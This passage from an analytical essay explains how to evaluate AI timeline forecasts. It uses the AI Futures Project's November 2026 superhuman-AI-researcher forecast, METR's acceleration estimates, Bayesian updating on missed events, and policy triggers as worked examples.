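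The record so far fits that worry. Astral Codex Ten says that the top AI forecasting systems have underestimated AI progress, as top human forecasters have, and both gave the 5% forecast for a Millennium problem. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog that they can't fix this by instructing a system to assume that AI will advance quickly, because it then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply for each one.

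Conditional forecasts would be the natural way to separate a system's view of the regime from its view of the events within it. About a year before the blog's article, the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions, and the experts still rated them below top superforecasters. Short lead times are another limit. All 297 scored questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament were due between January and May. Developers can have a system practise on older questions with only the information available at the time, but if they choose ordinary questions from fields where little is changing, the system will mostly learn that things tend to stay as they are.

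## How to read and use an AI timeline

A reader can look for weak points in an AI timeline as soon as it is published, even though nobody can score it until its dates arrive. The first step is to separate its claims about the regime, dates and specific events, and to ask which kind of claim the forecasters have got right before at a similar lead time. The reader can then check which of the supposed causes anyone has measured, and widen the date ranges to allow for errors that would affect every part of the forecast.

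On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a forecast that is useful to practise on. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive during 2027. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster in the group, had given a SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

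### Finding the claims

Lifland and colleagues' definition is roughly that a company has a SAR when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also forecast top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which would do virtually all tasks better than the best human experts, and give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

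The regime claim is that AI is now speeding up AI research, and the faster research will produce still better AI researchers. The date claim is 2027. The forecast makes few event claims. The closest is a warning that if companies train a SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe.

The arrival of a SAR would be hard to verify, because its definition depends on a choice that no company has to make. To check the 2027 forecast, a reader needs a substitute that outsiders can observe, such as a leading company's report that AI chose and ran most of the company's experiments in a given quarter.

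The date also depends on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown, and one is quite possible. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. If a reader thinks a SAR has a 55% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and sees a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that year out, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.55, or 44%. The forecasters should also say in advance what counts as substantial, because otherwise they could use any delay to excuse a miss.

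### The record behind each claim

The group's dates have moved a lot. In December 2025, its new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had. By April, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines were only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident. After METR's report came out, the blogger Zvi quoted Lifland in *Quickly, There's No Time* as saying that his median for a SAR had gone from about 2030 to 2027.

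Forecasters who move their dates both earlier and later may be responding to evidence, so the changes alone are no reason to distrust them. But if a median can move by about three years in three months, the new one is unlikely to be accurate to within a few months.

The regime claim has done somewhat better, although its record is short. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) warned that the company's argument did not account for the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it. METR found such a speed-up six months later. The AI Futures Project had also expected AI to accelerate its own development, but got the timing wrong. The most aggressive version of its August model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues now think AI has reached that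 level, which puts the speed-up five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, though most other measures have lagged behind it.

### Which causes anyone has measured

The argument for 2027 has several steps, and the evidence gets weaker along the way.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 | Measured, on tasks that are easy to check |
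| AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up | METR's judgement |
| Nothing will block further progress in the next 12 months | METR saw no major obstacle, but is not confident |
| Progress at this pace will soon produce a SAR | Extrapolated |

The figure of 1.7 combines the first two steps. The pace has risen by 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, which is added to the original pace of 1. METR would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. By the same calculation, AI's contribution would then be about 1.2-fold or 2.6-fold.

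The second step matters because a faster pace can have causes other than AI's help, such as the reasoning models that Epoch AI credits for the earlier acceleration. METR's summary, which thezvi quotes, says such causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff estimated a much larger effect in informal polls in October, saying the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and how fast individuals work is not the same as how fast the company progresses. If the staff are right, most of their extra speed isn't producing faster progress, perhaps because experiments still need computing power and time. Surveys like these are also easy to misreport. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to an earlier survey as a negative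 one.

The last step depends on research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying. People are still better at this than AI, and Lifland and colleagues treat it as the main thing AI needs to improve. But nobody has a well-tested measure of it or knows how much of it a SAR would need. The models' failure to design useful evaluations for METR suggests the gap may be larger than the extrapolations assume.

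The group had this problem earlier, when it used METR's time horizon to estimate when AI would automate coding. Lifland and colleagues concede that nobody knows how long the time horizon would need to be, or whether any finite one would be enough.

### Widening the dates

Lifland and colleagues used several methods, and the results look reassuringly close.

| Method | Predicted arrival of a SAR |
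|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in software researchers' speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

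The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent forecasts would be, because the methods rely heavily on information from one company about one burst of progress. If that burst was partly a one-time gain, or if tests of easily checked tasks exaggerate it, most of the dates are too early for the same reason. As in the toy model, adding more methods doesn't remove the shared error.

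A rough calculation shows how far the dates could move. Suppose a SAR arrives in September 2027, ten months after the forecast, with progress at 1.9 times the old pace. Reaching it then requires as much progress as 19 months at the old pace would bring. The same progress would take until January 2028 at 1.3 times the old pace, or until May 2027 at 3 times. The amount of progress needed is more uncertain than the pace. If a SAR needs twice as much as the extrapolation assumes, it arrives in July 2028 at 1.9 times the old pace and in April 2029 at 1.3 times.

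The February date needs particular caution. To get it, the forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which were rare even in the model's most aggressive version. These futures are a good guide if the model was sound and only its settings were unlikely, but such an unexpected estimate is also evidence against the model. If a reader was 90% sure of the model, under which a speed-up this large had a 4% chance, and 10% sure of a rival account under which it had a 40% chance, the weights after the estimate are 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The reader's confidence in the model therefore falls to 47%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake and could not reach strong conclusions.

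Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 not far below 50%, and thinks some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. With this much shared error among forecasts, the evidence better supports treating it as a possibility.

### What a missed event should change

Even a forecast with few event claims implies some. Suppose a reader gives a 60% chance to the regime in which AI keeps AI progress at twice its old pace through 2027. The reader also picks an event, such as a leading company crediting an AI with a major new training method by June, and gives it a 50% chance inside the regime and 20% outside. If June passes without the event, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of the regime:

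(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.30/0.62 = 0.48.

Each miss multiplies the odds of the regime by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. One miss should therefore weaken the reader's belief in the regime without overturning it. Five misses lower the probability of the regime to 13%, if the events are independent within each regime.

The last column of the table shows the results if the misses can have a common cause. It assumes a 40% chance, whether inside or outside the regime, of an obstacle that blocks all five events, such as a court order that keeps companies from publishing their research. Each event still has an overall chance of 50% inside the regime and 20% outside.

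| Misses in a row | Belief in the regime if misses are independent | Belief if one obstacle can block every event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 48% | 48% |
| 2 | 37% | 48% |
| 3 | 27% | 51% |
| 4 | 19% | 54% |
| 5 | 13% | 56% |

In the last column, belief in the regime recovers as the misses accumulate. By the fifth miss, the obstacle is 93% likely, and because it would have blocked the events in either regime, the misses are weak evidence about which regime this is. The reader should be able to check separately whether the court order exists, since a forecaster shouldn't be free to invent an obstacle after the fact.

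A hit moves belief in the other direction, from 60% to 79%. The two possible changes have to balance. With a 38% overall chance of the event, 0.38 × 79% + 0.62 × 48% gives the original 60%. A forecaster who would claim a hit as support must therefore accept a miss as evidence against the regime. One who never lowers their belief after a miss implies that the event was equally likely in both regimes, so a hit wouldn't support the regime either. If no other observation, such as a measured slowdown, could count against the regime, the forecaster is making no testable claim.

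### Planning for a broad range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord argued earlier in 2026 that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years, and many of them have broad ranges themselves. At the time, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2030 for AI as good as the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave it a 10% chance of arriving within about a year and a 10% chance of taking more than about 25 years. Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

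Shortening such a forecast to "2030" would lead to bad plans. Ord calculated that Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong. Ord also warned officials against picking whichever date in the credible range suits them, and against waiting for the uncertainty to resolve, since it may last until the change arrives.

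He thinks governments prepare too little for an early arrival, while people who work on AI safety may neglect projects that take five years or more to produce results. He gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value.

One of Ord's readers agreed about the uncertainty but objected that most people should still focus on early dates, because fewer people are preparing for them, the risks are greater, and plans can be more specific when the world has changed less. The reader also expected work aimed at an early arrival to be more useful if AI came late than work aimed at a late arrival would be if AI came early. The reader gave AI research a 50% chance of being fully automated within five years.

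That disagreement affects only some decisions. Suppose a five-year project would do three times as much good as the best short one if it finishes in time. It is the better choice unless the chance of AI arriving first exceeds two thirds, so Ord and his critic should both choose it. If it would do only 1.5 times as much good, that limit falls to one third, and they should choose different projects. Accepting the critic's point about leverage lowers the limit further, because the short project is then more valuable.

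Another reader objected that Ord's definition was too vague because it combined several thresholds that may not be reached together, such as AI that could take over from humanity and AI that doubles the pace of technological progress. Ord replied that a precise milestone also causes problems. If the milestone is AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, forecasters end up arguing about the hardest 1%, and planners must still work out how the milestone relates to the dangers they care about. Both points hold, since a vague target can be good enough for planning even though forecasts of it can't be scored.

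A third reader thought Ord overestimated how well people had prepared for an early arrival. Much of their work is research, which may not produce useful results in time, and too few of them are trying to slow AI down.

The November update shows how quickly a broad forecast can go out of date. Lifland and colleagues now give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while Kokotajlo's earlier forecast gave a similar milestone about a 27% chance by the forecast's peak in 2028. A good plan has to still work after such a change. Zvi asks that a plan neither presume that humanity has until after 2027 nor fail if AI takes longer.

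An earlier critic, a physicist who writes as titotal, also asked for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, and considered AI 2027's model too poorly validated to guide decisions. AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that it had never asked anyone to trust the model completely.

### Decisions that need only the regime

Some decisions make sense across a wide range of dates. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft US bill from June 2026 that would give a federal centre for testing AI $100 million a year and require AI developers to disclose more about safety and hire licensed auditors. A government has reason to do these things whether it expects AI to become much more powerful in 2027 or 2037. It needs only a rough earliest date, so that it can start early enough to have the centre's staff and the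 auditors in place.

The same bill would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Whether this ban is wise depends much more on when a SAR arrives. If one arrives in 2027, the ban would cover the whole transition, and only the federal government could respond with new rules on development. If it arrives in 2040, states would have many years to act after the ban ended. Deciding when a rule should take effect also depends on when a SAR is expected.

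Choosing which danger to test for requires forecasting events. Respondents to the AI Digest survey thought OpenAI would probably raise its risk level for cybersecurity but not for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised both. A government that had tested only for the danger respondents thought more likely would have missed the other. When event forecasts are this weak, paying for several kinds of test is safer.

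Employment policies need yet another date, because companies may take years to adopt a capable AI. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034, but only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of becoming able to. A programme for displaced workers that starts when a SAR arrives could therefore be many years early.

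Conditional forecasts can also mislead people who are deciding whether to slow AI down. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out, asking how likely one event is if another happens doesn't measure cause and effect. Companies are more likely to slow down after a frightening advance, so forecasters might give a higher chance of disaster if companies slow down than if they don't, even though slowing down would reduce the danger.

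### Triggers in place of dates

When nobody can forecast the date well, a decision-maker can use an observed indicator as the trigger for an action. For example, a rule might require companies to have an outside audit before each release once a named index passes a certain level. Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold is this kind of trigger, and the doubt over whether the company has crossed it shows that a trigger can fail when it is hard to tell whether it has been met.

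An indicator should be hard to dispute and closely tied to the danger, but few are both. In *AI #197*, Zvi reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure for pacing development. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. If the loss falls from 2.7 to 2.2, perplexity falls from about 15 to 9. This measure is precise, but it is taken on base models, before developers train them further, for example to reason through problems. A trigger based on it could therefore miss progress like that of the first reasoning models.

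Todd would pay most attention to Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, because it probably includes more coding by AI agents, which he considers most important for AI speeding up its own development. But Anthropic calculates this version itself, partly from unreleased models. METR compared the company's public risk report from August with private data and concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic also had a reason to withhold the evidence behind METR's findings. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a statement published by ETV Bharat, that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. A trigger like this needs an outside evaluator who can see the private data and announce whether the company has crossed the threshold,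 without revealing how.

A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. If an index rises by g points a year, evaluators take d years to confirm a result, and the response takes r years, the trigger should be g × (d + r) points below the dangerous level. For example, if the dangerous level is 190 on the Epoch index, the index rises 14 points a year, confirmation takes six months, and the response takes a year, the trigger should be at 190 − 14 × 1.5 = 169. If the pace then doubles to 28 points a year, the index will rise the remaining 21 points in nine months. Confirmation would take six of those months, leaving only three for the year-long response.

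At the faster pace, the trigger should have been at 148, which the best public models have already passed. A decision-maker who uses triggers doesn't need a date but still has to estimate the pace. It is therefore safer to set the trigger 18 months before the dangerous level would be reached at the fastest plausible pace, and to recalculate it whenever a new model comes out.
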